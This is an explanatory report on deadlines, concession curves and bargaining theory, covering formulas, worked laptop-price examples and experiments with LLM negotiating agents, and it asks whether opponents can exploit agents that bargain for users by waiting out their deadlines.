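# Deadlines and Concession Tactics in Automated Negotiation, and Whether AI Agents Bargaining for Users Can Be Exploited Through Them

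## Bargaining through an agent when time is limited

In automated negotiation, software makes and answers offers for a person or firm, called the principal. Older programs use formulas to set the next price. Newer ones use an LLM agent, a large language model that works over several steps, here reading the other side's messages, choosing a price and writing the reply. Both kinds usually have limited time. For example, the principal may need the goods by Friday, or an existing contract may be about to lapse. The software concedes as the deadline approaches, which gives an opponent who notices a reason to wait.

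In the simplest form of bargaining, two parties negotiate one price. One party names a figure, and the other accepts it, names a different one, or leaves. Economists call this alternating offers, and Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of it is still the usual starting point for theory. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, call it canonical and test LLM agents on a later game of the same family. Real exchanges can be short. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which copies of the company's model Claude traded employees' belongings, a seller's agent suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent countered with $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

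Suppose a buyer sends an agent to negotiate for a refurbished laptop. The agent opens at $500 and may go no higher than $800. It has ten rounds, each consisting of one offer from the agent and the seller's answer. The seller will not go below $600 and is in no hurry. The $800 and $600 are the limit prices (often called "reservation prices"), the worst price each party will accept. The bargaining range lies between them, and its width, $200, is the surplus the two parties have to divide. A sale anywhere in the range leaves both better off than no sale.

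The surplus share is the fraction of that $200 that one party captures. At a price p, the buyer's share is (800 − p)/200 and the seller's is (p − 600)/200, so each gets half at $700, and the buyer gets a tenth at $780. If there is no deal, both shares count as zero. A buyer's agent that agreed to $830 would leave the buyer with a negative share, which is worse than no deal.

The seller will certainly refuse the opening offer of $500, which lies outside the range. The offer is not a mistake, because neither side knows the other's limit ($600 for the seller and $800 for the buyer), and each can learn about it only from offers and refusals. A refusal is poor evidence of that limit, since a seller who turns down $650 may have a limit of $700, or may have a limit of $600 and suspect that a higher offer is coming.

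Limit prices usually come from somewhere. If a shop sells the same laptop for $800, the shop is the buyer's outside option, what a party gets if the present negotiation fails, and there is no reason to pay this seller more than the shop charges. Should the shop cut its price to $720, the buyer's sensible limit drops to $720 as well and the range shrinks to $120. The same goes for the seller, who can be relaxed about a refusal if another customer is likely to turn up next week. (Talking to several sellers at once is, among other things, a way of acquiring outside options.)

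### Deadlines, discounting and urgency

A deadline is the moment after which a party can gain nothing from a deal. Discounting is a gradual loss of the deal's value with delay, and many real buyers face both. Economists usually write discounting as a factor δ, a little below one, that multiplies the value once for every further round. Suppose a deal is worth $100 to the buyer in round one. With a deadline after round ten and no discounting, it is still worth $100 in round ten but nothing in round eleven. With δ = 0.95 and no deadline, it is worth $95 in round two, $63 in round ten and about $60 in round eleven. A buyer who faces only the deadline therefore loses nothing by holding out until round ten, provided that a deal does come then, while a buyer who discounts loses some of the deal's value with every refusal.

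The laptop buyer's deadline is a number of rounds, so the agent can track it by counting offers, and it doesn't matter how long either side thinks. If the deadline were ten minutes instead of ten rounds, the seller could use up the buyer's time by answering slowly. A seller who takes four minutes over each answer leaves time for two full exchanges, and the time the agent spends composing its own messages comes out of the same ten minutes. The agent would also need a clock or some other way of knowing how much time has passed.

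The outcome also depends on who knows about the deadline. When a software subscription lapses on a date in the contract, both parties know it. The laptop seller has no such date, and will learn that round ten is the last only if the agent mentions it or the pattern of its offers reveals it. Keeping a deadline private may usually be sensible, but it can lose a deal. A seller who doesn't know that round ten is the last may refuse a price it would have accepted over no sale, because it expects an eleventh round.

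Urgency is how strongly a party prefers an early deal, for whatever reason. Deadlines and discounting both create urgency, and with an LLM agent an instruction alone may be enough. If a principal types "please get this done today", the agent may hurry even though the purchase could easily wait a month. Liang and Xu use discount factors to distinguish the principal's economic patience, which depends on how much the principal actually loses by waiting, from the agent's strategic patience, which is the discount factor in its prompt and which the principal can choose freely.

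That choice mattered a great deal in their experiments, which comprised 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The patience figures in the prompts accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the surplus. Both agents could see both figures, so the result applies to urgency that the opponent already knows about. It also applies to gradual discounting, and a sudden cut-off after ten rounds might work differently.

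### Who bargains through agents now

Large firms used automated negotiators before consumers did. Before today's LLM agents, Fortune (2021) described how Walmart was using software from the start-up Pactum to negotiate supplier contracts that were individually too small to occupy a human negotiator but together worth a great deal of money. One of Pactum's founders said customers gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability per deal. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported that by July 2026 Walmart had deployed Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Liang and Xu, who describe Pactum's present product as LLM agents, put the number of suppliers in the thousands.

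A newer entrant, Vertice (2026), handles software purchasing for other firms. On 8 September 2026 it announced Ana, an agent that negotiates software purchases. The company says Ana had already handled $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations, or roughly $120,000 each. These figures don't measure how good the prices were.

Firms differ in how much they leave to the software. According to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, a human expert at the shipping company Maersk approves the final agreement, while Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for cheap, frequently purchased goods without human approval. A human approver would presumably catch a laptop priced at $830, but might not catch one at $780 when $700 had been available, because the finished contract doesn't record the price the seller would have accepted.

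Consumer agents can now spend money, but there is much less evidence that they haggle. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal assistants inside ChatGPT, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts the user connects. Ortiz (2026) describes in *Dots opens up* a companion feature, Wallet, which lets users in the United States approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT.

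The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are of the same sort. In one, a Dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it notices that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. These are comparison shopping and claiming what a shop has already promised. Neither side makes a concession, so there is no concession schedule for an opponent to infer. An assistant that can write emails and make payments has most of the tools it needs to haggle, but that doesn't show that people use it to do so.

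Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, an agent that bargains for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. The fullest public account of agents haggling for individuals describes an experiment Anthropic ran in December 2025. Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them, in under ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then negotiated without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

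Anthropic also ran three other versions of the same market, and in two of the four, some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The folding bike that sold for $65 went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling. The comparison was between models, not deadlines, but the fairness ratings are relevant to anyone who bargains through an agent in a hurry. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the even point, participants rated the fairness of deals at an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, so people who had done worse generally did not notice.

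A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents haggle over books that employees in six offices wanted to give away. The researchers re-ran each trading floor dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The agents fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Swapping books differs from bargaining over a price, but an agent that does not know how long its principal can wait lacks much the same kind of information.

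### Overpaying and missing the deal

If the laptop buyer's agent accepts the seller's $780 offer in round ten, the buyer keeps $20 of the surplus and the seller gets $180. A sale at $700, which the seller's limit would have allowed, would have left the buyer with $80 more and the seller with $80 less. The first way an agent can fail is by conceding too much as time runs out, in which case the opponent gains every dollar the principal loses. Accepting in round ten was the right move if the only alternative was no deal. The fault lies in whatever earlier behaviour by the agent made $780 a good price for the seller to hold out for.

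Now suppose the seller asks for $700 in round ten, the last round. The agent has miscounted the rounds and counters with $660 as though more remained, so the negotiation ends without a deal. The buyer loses $100 of surplus, and the seller loses $100 minus whatever it recovers by selling to the next customer. A self-interested opponent has no motive to cause this second failure because it gains nothing from it, but it may well do so by accident while trying to cause the first.

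Average surplus share does not distinguish an agent that overpays from one that often fails to reach a deal. If an item is worth $800 to the buyer and $600 to the seller, an agent that always buys at $780 averages 10% of the available surplus. So does an agent that buys at $700 in a fifth of its negotiations and gets no deal in the rest. The seller gains an average of $180 per negotiation from the first agent and $20 from the second. Surplus share therefore means little without the rate of agreement. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show that an agent bargains well, since an agent can always get a deal by paying enough.

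Liang and Xu report losses from both delay and bad contracts, though in a game about quantities and payments where discounting reduces the value of later agreements. Their agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. This delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the attainable surplus. The least capable models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagship models. Unlike delay, such a contract can benefit the counterpart. Given these differences by capability, results from weak models may not apply to strong ones.

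Tactics that reduce the risk of a bad deal can increase the risk of no deal, and vice versa. An agent that holds firm until just before the deadline (a Boulware tactic) gives away little early on but may run out of time to reach an agreement. One that makes most of its concessions at the start (a Conceder tactic) seldom misses a deal, but it often accepts worse terms.

An agent's exploitability is how much more an opponent can gain at its expense by adapting to its behaviour than by not adapting. A high price alone doesn't prove exploitation, because the seller may have been stubborn or lucky. Suppose the agent raises its offer every round and reaches $800 in round ten. A seller who decided beforehand on $700 sells when the offer reaches that price. A seller who has recognised the pattern refuses every offer until round ten and gets $800. The second seller gains an extra $100, half the surplus,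 by adapting to the agent.

Earlier work gives some reason to expect LLM agents to be vulnerable in this way. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites Schneider and colleagues (2024) for the finding that people can easily exploit models through adversarial prompting and persistence, and Qian and colleagues (2026) for the finding that models concede on trades where a human would hold out. However, persistence is not quite the same as waiting for a deadline, and the models of 2024 are long out of date. A narrower test of a present-day agent would need to show whether an opponent who has worked out the agent's timing gets a better price than one who has not and, if not, whether the agent prevents this by letting good deals lapse.

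## Rules that set concessions by the clock

A programmer who gives a negotiating agent a deadline can fix the agent's whole series of offers in advance. The best-known rule for doing so is the time-dependent tactic, which Faratin, Sierra and Jennings set out in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (1998). They had in mind a British Telecom process for quoting the price of a network, in which software agents for sales, design, surveying and legal advice had to agree on terms with one another and with outside firms that vetted customers. Each side kept its limits and its reasoning private, so no agent could calculate the best possible deal. The tactic needs only what an agent knows about itself:

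offer at time t = opening + (limit − opening) × (t/T)^(1/β)

Here T is the deadline, t is the time used so far, and β (beta) is a positive number that the programmer chooses. The last factor is the conceded fraction, which rises from zero at the start to one at the deadline. A seller can use the same formula, but its offers fall because its limit is below its opening price.

The laptop buyer from the previous section starts at $500, has a limit of $800 and has ten rounds. Three values of beta give these offers:

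| Round | β = 0.5 (Boulware) | β = 1 (linear) | β = 2 (Conceder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $503 | $530 | $595 |
| 2 | $512 | $560 | $634 |
| 5 | $575 | $650 | $712 |
| 8 | $692 | $740 | $768 |
| 9 | $743 | $770 | $785 |
| 10 | $800 | $800 | $800 |

The formula gives exactly $500 only at t = 0, before the first round. The Boulware buyer has conceded a quarter of its range by halfway to the deadline and adds $57 to its offer in the last round. The Conceder adds $95 in the first round and $15 in the last.

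A seller who accepts the first offer above its $600 limit gets $608 from the Boulware buyer in round six, $620 from the linear buyer in round four, or $634 from the Conceder in round two. A seller who waits until round ten gets $800 from any of them. Beta therefore affects when an impatient seller makes a deal and at what price, but not the price a patient seller gets.

Faratin and colleagues mention in a footnote that Boulware tactics rest on the assumption that the range is narrow, so the final offer hardly differs from the first. But the laptop buyer's range is $300 wide, which makes the late jump in its offer well worth waiting for if you are the seller.

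### Variants of the formula

Some papers write the exponent as β instead of 1/β, which swaps the labels, so a β of 2 gives the Boulware column above. Others change only the letter. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a concession factor c, and values below 1 are Boulware, as they are here. It also applies the curve to a target utility, a score for the whole deal, instead of a price. This is usual when the parties bargain over several issues at once, and the agent then has to find a package of terms that reaches the target.

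The original formula also has an optional constant, κ (kappa), between zero and one. The conceded fraction becomes κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β), so the agent starts with a fraction κ of its range already conceded. With κ = 0.1, the laptop buyer would start at $530. Adding κ has the same effect as choosing a different opening price.

In the exponential variant, the conceded fraction is κ raised to the power (1 − t/T)^β, and κ must be above zero. With κ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the exponential buyer offers $559 in round five, while the polynomial formula with the same constants gives about $598. With very small betas, an agent using the exponential formula waits longer before conceding than one using the polynomial formula, and with large betas it concedes less at the beginning. A beta of 1 gives a straight line only in the polynomial version.

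According to *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), which reuses the formula for freight rates, the 1998 paper left beta as a constant for the system's builder to choose and called its selection an open problem.

### Resources, imitation and mixtures

Faratin and colleagues treated time as one resource among several that can run out. Their resource-dependent tactics apply similar curves to money, bandwidth or the number of counterparts still negotiating.

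One version keeps the time curve but moves the deadline. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, a forerunner of the 1998 paper, set the deadline at the current time plus μN/L, where μ is the time the agent considers reasonable for one counterpart, N is the number of counterparts, and L is the average number of messages exchanged with each so far. If μ is 20, a buyer who has exchanged four messages with a single seller has five time steps left. It would have fifteen if it had exchanged four messages with each of three sellers. After ten messages with one seller it has two, so the agent hurries more as a conversation gets longer and less when there are more sellers.

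In a second version, the conceded fraction is κ + (1 − κ)e^(−r), where r is the amount of the resource remaining. If r is the number of rounds left and κ is zero, this is effectively a Boulware tactic, and the laptop buyer offers $515 with three rounds to go, $541 with two, $610 with one and $800 with none.

Behaviour-dependent tactics, also called imitative tactics, copy the opponent's concessions regardless of the time left. Suppose the seller cuts its price from $900 to $810 when the buyer's last offer was $540. Under relative tit-for-tat, the buyer multiplies its offer by 900/810 to get $600. Under absolute tit-for-tat, it raises its offer by the same $90, to $630, plus or minus a random amount that can help the two sides escape a deadlock. A third kind bases the offer on the opponent's concessions over several recent rounds. In every case, the agent stays within its own limits.

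Imitation gives some protection against an opponent who simply waits, since an opponent who concedes nothing gets no concessions in return. However, Sierra and colleagues point out that two imitators may negotiate forever unless something else limits their time.

An agent can also mix tactics by giving each a weight and offering the weighted average. The weights for any one issue add up to one. If a seller's time-dependent tactic gives a price of $760 and its imitative tactic gives $720, and the first has three times the weight, the seller asks for $750. Faratin and colleagues reserve the word "strategy" for how an agent changes these weights during the negotiation. Their example is an agent that starts with a Boulware tactic and gradually shifts weight to a Conceder tactic as time runs out.

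### When to accept

The agent also needs a rule for answering offers. In the 1998 model, it rejects any offer that arrives after its deadline. Before then, it accepts any offer at least as good for it as the counter-offer it is about to send. Otherwise, it sends the counter-offer.

This means that an agent can accept a price in round eight that it refused in round three. If the seller asks for $700 throughout, the Conceder buyer accepts instead of making its fifth offer, which would have been $712. The linear buyer accepts instead of making its seventh offer, and the Boulware buyer instead of making its ninth. All three pay $700, so when the seller's price is fixed and below the buyer's limit, the shape of the curve affects only how long the deal takes.

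The rule compares the opponent's offer with the agent's own plan, not with what the opponent might offer next. *What to Bid and When to Stop* (Baarslag, 2014) opens with the story of the inventor Leo Baekeland, who travelled to meet George Eastman intending to ask $50,000 for his photographic paper business and doubting that he would get $25,000. Eastman spoke first and offered a million, and Baekeland accepted at once. An agent following the 1998 rule would have done the same, even though a buyer who opens at a million might well go higher.

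Baarslag's thesis treats acceptance as a separate component from the choice of bids and the model of the opponent, so that researchers can improve each one independently. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* compares a range of acceptance conditions across many bidding strategies and scenarios, and the new ones it proposes outperformed the others.

### The 1998 experiments

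Faratin and colleagues tested nine groups of tactics against one another. Three were time-dependent (Boulware, linear and Conceder), three resource-dependent and three imitative. In each negotiation, one buyer and one seller bargained only over price, and their limits always overlapped, so a deal was always possible. To test the effect of deadlines, they generated 200 random environments with long deadlines and 200 with short ones. Their illustrative plots use 60 ticks of a discrete clock for a long deadline and 10 for a short one. The researchers drew the two sides' deadlines separately, so one side often had more time than the other.

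The main measure was utility, defined as an agent's gain as a fraction of its own acceptable price range, with no deal counting as zero. This differs from the agent's share of the surplus. The researchers also recorded the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, the utility in those deals alone, and the number of messages. They calculated a cost-adjusted score by taxing each message. The benchmark was the price halfway between the two parties' limits, which they would reach if both disclosed their limits truthfully and split the difference.

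When deadlines were long, the linear tactic got the most utility, along with two resource-dependent tactics that behaved much like it. The imitators were close behind, followed by Boulware agents and then Conceders. The researchers had expected Boulware agents to do best. These agents got high utility from the deals they made, but they made markedly fewer deals than the rest. They had very low betas in this test and hardly conceded until the end. When the researchers added milder versions, those closer to linear did better.

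The linear agents also beat the split-the-difference benchmark. When price is the only issue, any gain one side makes over the halfway point is the other side's loss, so the linear agents' success depended on the Conceders in the population. Faratin and colleagues attributed the failure of their prediction about Boulware agents to the mix of tactics.

With short deadlines, most tactics made far fewer deals. Only the Conceders kept making deals at roughly their earlier rate, and they overtook the Boulware agents in utility. The linear tactic was still the best. The resource-dependent tactics that had done well with plenty of time did worse because they measured time by the number of messages exchanged, regardless of the deadline. An agent that expected a longer negotiation was still holding firm when time ran out, so it lost deals by conceding too little.

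Once messages carried a tax, Conceders beat Boulware agents even with long deadlines, since Boulware agents used the most messages and Conceders the fewest.

Against a buyer that started low, a seller got better prices by opening near the top of its range than near the bottom, where the buyer could accept the seller's first offers at once. For Boulware agents, a more generous opening brought more deals, but at lower utility.

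Such results can depend heavily on details of the set-up. In the early runs, buyers did better than sellers with every tactic, though the researchers had expected no difference. Part of the reason was that some tactics imitated the opponent's concessions in percentage terms, and 10% off a high price is more money than 10% added to a low one. The rest of the gap arose because the buyer always moved first. A Conceder that moves second makes its first offer one tick later, when its curve already puts the offer close to its limit. The gap disappeared when the researchers removed the imitators and chose the first mover at random.

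No agent in these experiments tried to work out an opponent's concession curve and hold out for the offers at its end. The results therefore show which tactics do well against a mix of opponents, but not whether those tactics can be exploited. Time-dependent tactics later became standard test opponents. According to *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, an analysis of a 2011 competition between negotiation programs, the competition was held partly because researchers were testing many new strategies only against relatively simple ones of this kind.

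### Choosing offers from beliefs about the opponent

A fixed curve depends on the agent's own opening, limit and deadline, not on how likely the opponent is to accept a given offer. In *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues object that time-dependent tactics and several competition winners make "largely unfounded choices on how much to concede". Their method starts from an estimated probability of acceptance for every possible offer, then looks for the series of offers with the highest expected payoff, given how many the agent has time to make.

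For two successive offers with utilities U1 and U2 and acceptance probabilities p1 and p2, the expected payoff is p1U1 + (1 − p1)p2U2, minus any cost of negotiating. The formula extends in the same way to longer series of offers.

The best series always runs from the offer the agent likes most to the one it likes least, whatever the probabilities. Swapping two neighbouring offers matters only if the opponent would have accepted both, and then the agent does better by sending the one it prefers first. Conceding over time therefore follows from the mathematics, so a programmer doesn't have to assume it.

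To choose which offers to include, the algorithm first picks the offer with the highest product of probability and utility. It then keeps adding whichever offer raises the expected payoff most, until it has filled the available rounds or the next offer would add less to the payoff than the extra round takes away. Finally, it sorts the chosen offers by utility and sends them in that order. Baarslag and colleagues proved that this step-by-step selection gives the best series for the agent's current estimates if each extra round reduces the payoff by at least as much as the one before, which is true of a plain deadline.

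In the simplest example, two parties divide a pie. The agent demands a share x, and the opponent accepts with probability 1 − x. If only one offer remains, the agent maximises x(1 − x), which gives a demand of 0.5 and an expected payoff of 0.25. If two remain, the agent can still expect 0.25 after a refusal of the first, so it maximises x(1 − x) + 0.25x and demands 0.625. In general, if v is the best demand with n offers left, the best demand with n + 1 left is 1/2 + v²/2. The demands with one, two, three and four offers left are 0.5, 0.625, 0.695 and 0.742.

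Suppose the laptop buyer's agent estimates that the chance of the seller accepting an offer rises evenly from zero at $500 to 100% at $800. With ten rounds, it offers $542 in round one, $560 in round five, $591 in round eight and $650 in round ten. The offers rise slowly and then faster, as a Boulware agent's do, but they stop halfway to the limit. By its own estimates, the agent runs about a 5% risk that the seller will refuse all ten offers.

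A seller with a limit of $600 who refuses every offer until the last round gets $650 from the belief-based agent, but $800 from an agent on any fixed curve. If the seller's limit is $700, however, the belief-based agent loses a deal that an agent on a fixed curve would have made.

This result depends heavily on the probabilities and on the assumption that they are independent. A real seller who has just refused $591 is probably less likely to accept $612 than the agent thought at the start. If the seller has one fixed limit, equally likely to be anywhere between $500 and $800, and takes the first offer that reaches it, the ten offers should rise in equal steps from $527 to $773. That is a linear concession, the shape that did best in 1998, except that it stops $27 short of the $800 limit.

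Baarslag and colleagues have the agent update its estimates and recalculate after every exchange, which should capture some of the information in a refusal. But a seller may be able to exploit these updates by refusing repeatedly, leading the agent to estimate that only a high price will be accepted.

In their tests, an agent using the method competed with a linear time-dependent agent and the winners of the 2010, 2011 and 2012 negotiating-agent competitions. The scenarios had between 27 and 1,600 possible agreements, and the deadlines ranged from 5 to 25 rounds. With a 15-round deadline, the method averaged a utility of 0.95 in the largest scenario, while its four rivals averaged between 0.85 and 0.89. In the smallest scenario, one rival matched the method's average of 0.88. The method's advantage was greater when deadlines were shorter.

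These conditions heavily favoured the method. The opponent accepted offers with fixed probabilities, and the agent was told the exact values. The researchers also discarded the opponent's counter-offers. They say the win was to be expected, since no other agent made optimal use of that knowledge. The size of the advantage still helps show how much an accurate forecast is worth. But the opponent's willingness to accept never depended on the time, so the tests could not show how the method performs against an opponent that waits for the deadline.

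### Unequal deadlines and last-round concessions

The laptop seller can also use a time-dependent tactic, for example with a beta of 0.5, an opening price of $900 and a limit of $600, answering each offer in the same round. If both sides have ten rounds, the buyer offers $692 in round eight and the seller asks for $708. The buyer accepts because its own next offer would have been $743. Sierra and colleagues proved that two time-dependent agents with overlapping ranges always agree if their deadlines are equal, because each offers its limit at the deadline.

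The proof fails when the deadlines differ. If the buyer has ten rounds and the seller has fourteen, the price rises to $776. If the seller has seventeen, the buyer pays its full $800. If the seller has eighteen, there is no deal. The buyer offers $800 in round ten, its last, but the seller's schedule still sets its demand at $807, so the seller refuses an offer $200 above its own limit and loses that gain. The seller's acceptance rule compares the offer only with its own next demand and doesn't consider that refusing may mean no sale. Some of the deals that Boulware agents missed in the 1998 experiments presumably failed in this way.

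The extreme case is an agent that concedes nothing until the last round and then goes straight to its limit. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) calls this tactic "sit-and-wait" and suggests that a monopolist might use it. *AAPPeC* (2015), which describes agents that bargain over payment for consumers' personal data, cites a 2008 result by Bo and colleagues that sit-and-wait is the dominant time-dependent tactic, meaning that no other time-dependent tactic does better, whatever the opponent does.

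The laptop example partly supports this. Against a seller that lowers its price linearly from $900 to $600 over ten rounds, a buyer that concedes linearly pays $710, while a buyer that stays at $500 gets the seller down to $630 in round nine and accepts. If the seller also waits, the buyer has to offer $800 in round ten, and the seller, which was about to offer $600, accepts. If the seller had made the first offer in that round, the price would have been $600, so the order of offers determines who gets the entire surplus.

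No other beta would have helped the buyer against that seller, because every curve reaches $800 in round ten. But a buyer free to stop at $700 would have got the laptop for that price. Sitting and waiting is the best tactic here only among rules that must end at the limit.

The sit-and-wait tactic also depends on the seller still being there. If a linear seller's deadline is round eight, it offers $600 in that round, and the waiting buyer, whose next planned offer is still $500, refuses and gets no deal. A linear buyer would have bought from the same seller for $680. The waiting buyer also loses the deal if it counts on eleven rounds when there are ten, because it offers only $500 in the real last round. A buyer with a beta of 0.5 that makes the same mistake offers $748, which the seller may well accept.

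Some opponents never concede, and *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls such an agent a Hardliner. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a competition agent that makes drastic late concessions to opponents it classes as Boulware-like but none to Hardliners. The reasoning is that in a tournament, where agents' scores are compared, a failed negotiation hurts a Hardliner more than it hurts ChargingBoul. A user who needs one laptop by Friday gains nothing from the Hardliner's loss. If there is no other seller and the price is below the user's limit, the user would do better to pay it.

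## How a deadline shifts bargaining power

Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers has no deadline, so the parties can go on refusing each other for ever, and only discounting pushes them towards a deal. The discount factor, which applies once for every further offer, is δ1 for the party that opens and δ2 for the other. Both parties know both factors and the size of the surplus. In equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing its own plan alone, the opening party's share is

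(1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

and the other party gets the rest.

The formula follows from what each party could get by refusing an offer. The opening party gets a share v1 when it proposes, and the other party gets v2 when it proposes. If the other party refuses the opening party's offer, it can get v2 one offer later, which is worth δ2v2 to it now. The opening party therefore offers exactly δ2v2 and keeps v1 = 1 − δ2v2. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives v2 = 1 − δ1v1, and solving the two equations gives the formula.

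Suppose the laptop buyer and the seller know each other's limits, $800 and $600, and the buyer makes the first offer. If both discount factors are 0.95, the buyer gets 51% of the $200 surplus and pays about $697. If the buyer's factor is 0.9 because it loses more by waiting, its share falls to 34% and the price rises to $731. The seller then gains $131. If it refused and made the next offer, it could gain $138, but the delay would reduce the value of that gain to the same $131 today. So the seller has no reason to refuse, the buyer has no reason to offer more, and they agree on the first offer.

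### A deadline that both sides know

*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) adds a deadline to this game and solves it by backward induction, starting with the last offer. If only one offer remains, the proposer can take everything (in practice, almost everything), since the other side gets nothing by refusing. If two remain, the opening party knows the other will take everything next time, so it has to offer δ, the discount factor, now and keeps 1 − δ. With n offers and the same δ for both sides, the opening party's share is 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ and so on, up to n terms.

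When δ is 0.95, that gives the opening party 100% with one offer, 5% with two, 95% with three and 10% with four. The swings shrink slowly as the number of offers grows. The laptop buyer would pay about $759 if the deadline allowed ten offers and $639 if it allowed eleven, because the seller would make the last offer with ten and the buyer would make it with eleven. With a very distant deadline, the opening party's share approaches Rubinstein's 1/(1 + δ), or 51%. The two sides still agree immediately, because both can work out how the last round would go.

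Real bargainers don't seem to reason this way. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, had people play alternating-offer games under three methods of making delay costly. The number of periods didn't affect behaviour under any of the methods, and the evidence on whether the discount factor affected it was mixed.

### Private deadlines and the waiting game

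In *Bargaining with Deadlines* (1999), Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan assumed that two parties bargain over a single issue, have nobody else to deal with, and each have a firm, private deadline. Both know the size of the surplus and how likely each possible deadline is. They can make and accept offers at any time and in any order, and messages arrive instantly. Each party is fully rational and knows that the other is too.

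On these premises, the only equilibrium outcome is that both parties wait until the earlier deadline, and the party facing it then concedes everything. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, point out that the parties only ever offer to take the whole surplus or give all of it away. The laptop buyer pays $800 if its own deadline comes first and $600 if the seller's does. This is the sit-and-wait tactic again, but here the parties choose it by reasoning about each other instead of being programmed to use it.

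Two rational parties can't split the difference on the first day if neither knows the other's deadline. Suppose each deadline is equally likely to fall on any of the next 100 days, and a mediator proposes an even split that takes effect only if both accept. A party whose deadline is day 80 will outlast about 80% of opponents, so it can expect about 80% of the surplus by waiting, and it refuses. So does everyone with a deadline after day 50. That leaves only parties with deadlines in the first 50 days who might accept. But a party whose deadline is day 40 will outlast about 80% of this smaller group, so it refuses too, along with everyone after day 25. By the same reasoning, those with deadlines after day 12 refuse, then those after day 6, until nobody who can wait is willing to accept.

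A direct offer has the same problem. A party that offers 60% of the surplus on day five suggests that its deadline is early, so the recipient should hold out for more. A recipient that accepts suggests that its own deadline was even earlier, in which case the offerer could have gotten the whole surplus by waiting.

Sandholm and Vulkan found that in most cases neither discounting nor risk aversion breaks the deadlock, even though discounting means both sides lose by waiting. Discounting matters only when it is steep relative to the time available. In the mediator example, a loss of 1% a day only slows the collapse. Parties with deadlines after about day 70 refuse the even split first, then those with deadlines after about day 43, then those with progressively earlier deadlines. At 5% a day, however, even a party that can wait the full 100 days expects to get only about 19% of the surplus in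 present value by waiting, so everyone takes the even split at once.

### Where the premises fail

A party that plans to concede at the last instant has to be certain that its message will arrive in time. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, studied a game in which every offer arrives after a random delay. Their bargainers stall early, make and reject offers later on, and either agree late or miss the deadline. The expected split is still close to even, because the random delay makes a last-second ultimatum risky and removes most of the sender's advantage. The delay also causes some deals to fail, which hurts both sides.

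Unreliable delivery of offers doesn't lead to earlier agreement, though. In *Simultaneous-Offers Bargaining and the Deadline Effect*, Evans (2000) gave each proposal a small chance of not arriving and made both sides slightly unsure what the other would get without a deal. In every equilibrium where neither side randomises, they agreed only in the final period. An uncertain deadline may lead to earlier agreement. *Optimism deadline effect and stochastic deadlines* attributes last-minute deals to both sides' optimism about their own bargaining power, and shows that the delay disappears if the deadline is random and offers can follow one another very quickly.

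Full rationality includes the assumption that bargainers know which period they are in. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) drops this assumption and analyses bargainers who lose track. In one equilibrium, the proposer always makes a greedy offer before the last period and sometimes makes a fair one in the last. The respondent is unsure whether a fair offer is still to come, and so accepts greedy offers only some of the time. The proposer is in effect probing for a moment when the respondent believes it is late in the negotiation. In two other equilibria, neither party randomises and they agree without delay.

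A program that follows a fixed concession curve departs from full rationality in a simpler way, because it will reach its limit at its deadline whatever the other side does. Fatima and colleagues study a similar case in their paper on incomplete information. Each agent knows that the other's concessions depend on time but doesn't know its curve. It assigns probabilities to two possible deadlines and two possible limit prices for the other agent.

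Suppose the laptop buyer has ten rounds and believes the seller's deadline is either round six or round nine. The seller will come down to its limit by its deadline, so the buyer never needs to offer more than that limit, which it believes is $600. The buyer can raise its offer to $600 by round six and stay there, or hold back and reach $600 only in round nine. Fatima and colleagues first examine a buyer that gains from a later deal, perhaps because payment would fall due later. By holding back, this buyer gains more if the seller stays until round nine but loses the deal if the seller leaves after round six. In their tests, holding back was better only when the probability of the earlier deadline was below about 0.3. That threshold rose as the two possible deadlines moved further apart.

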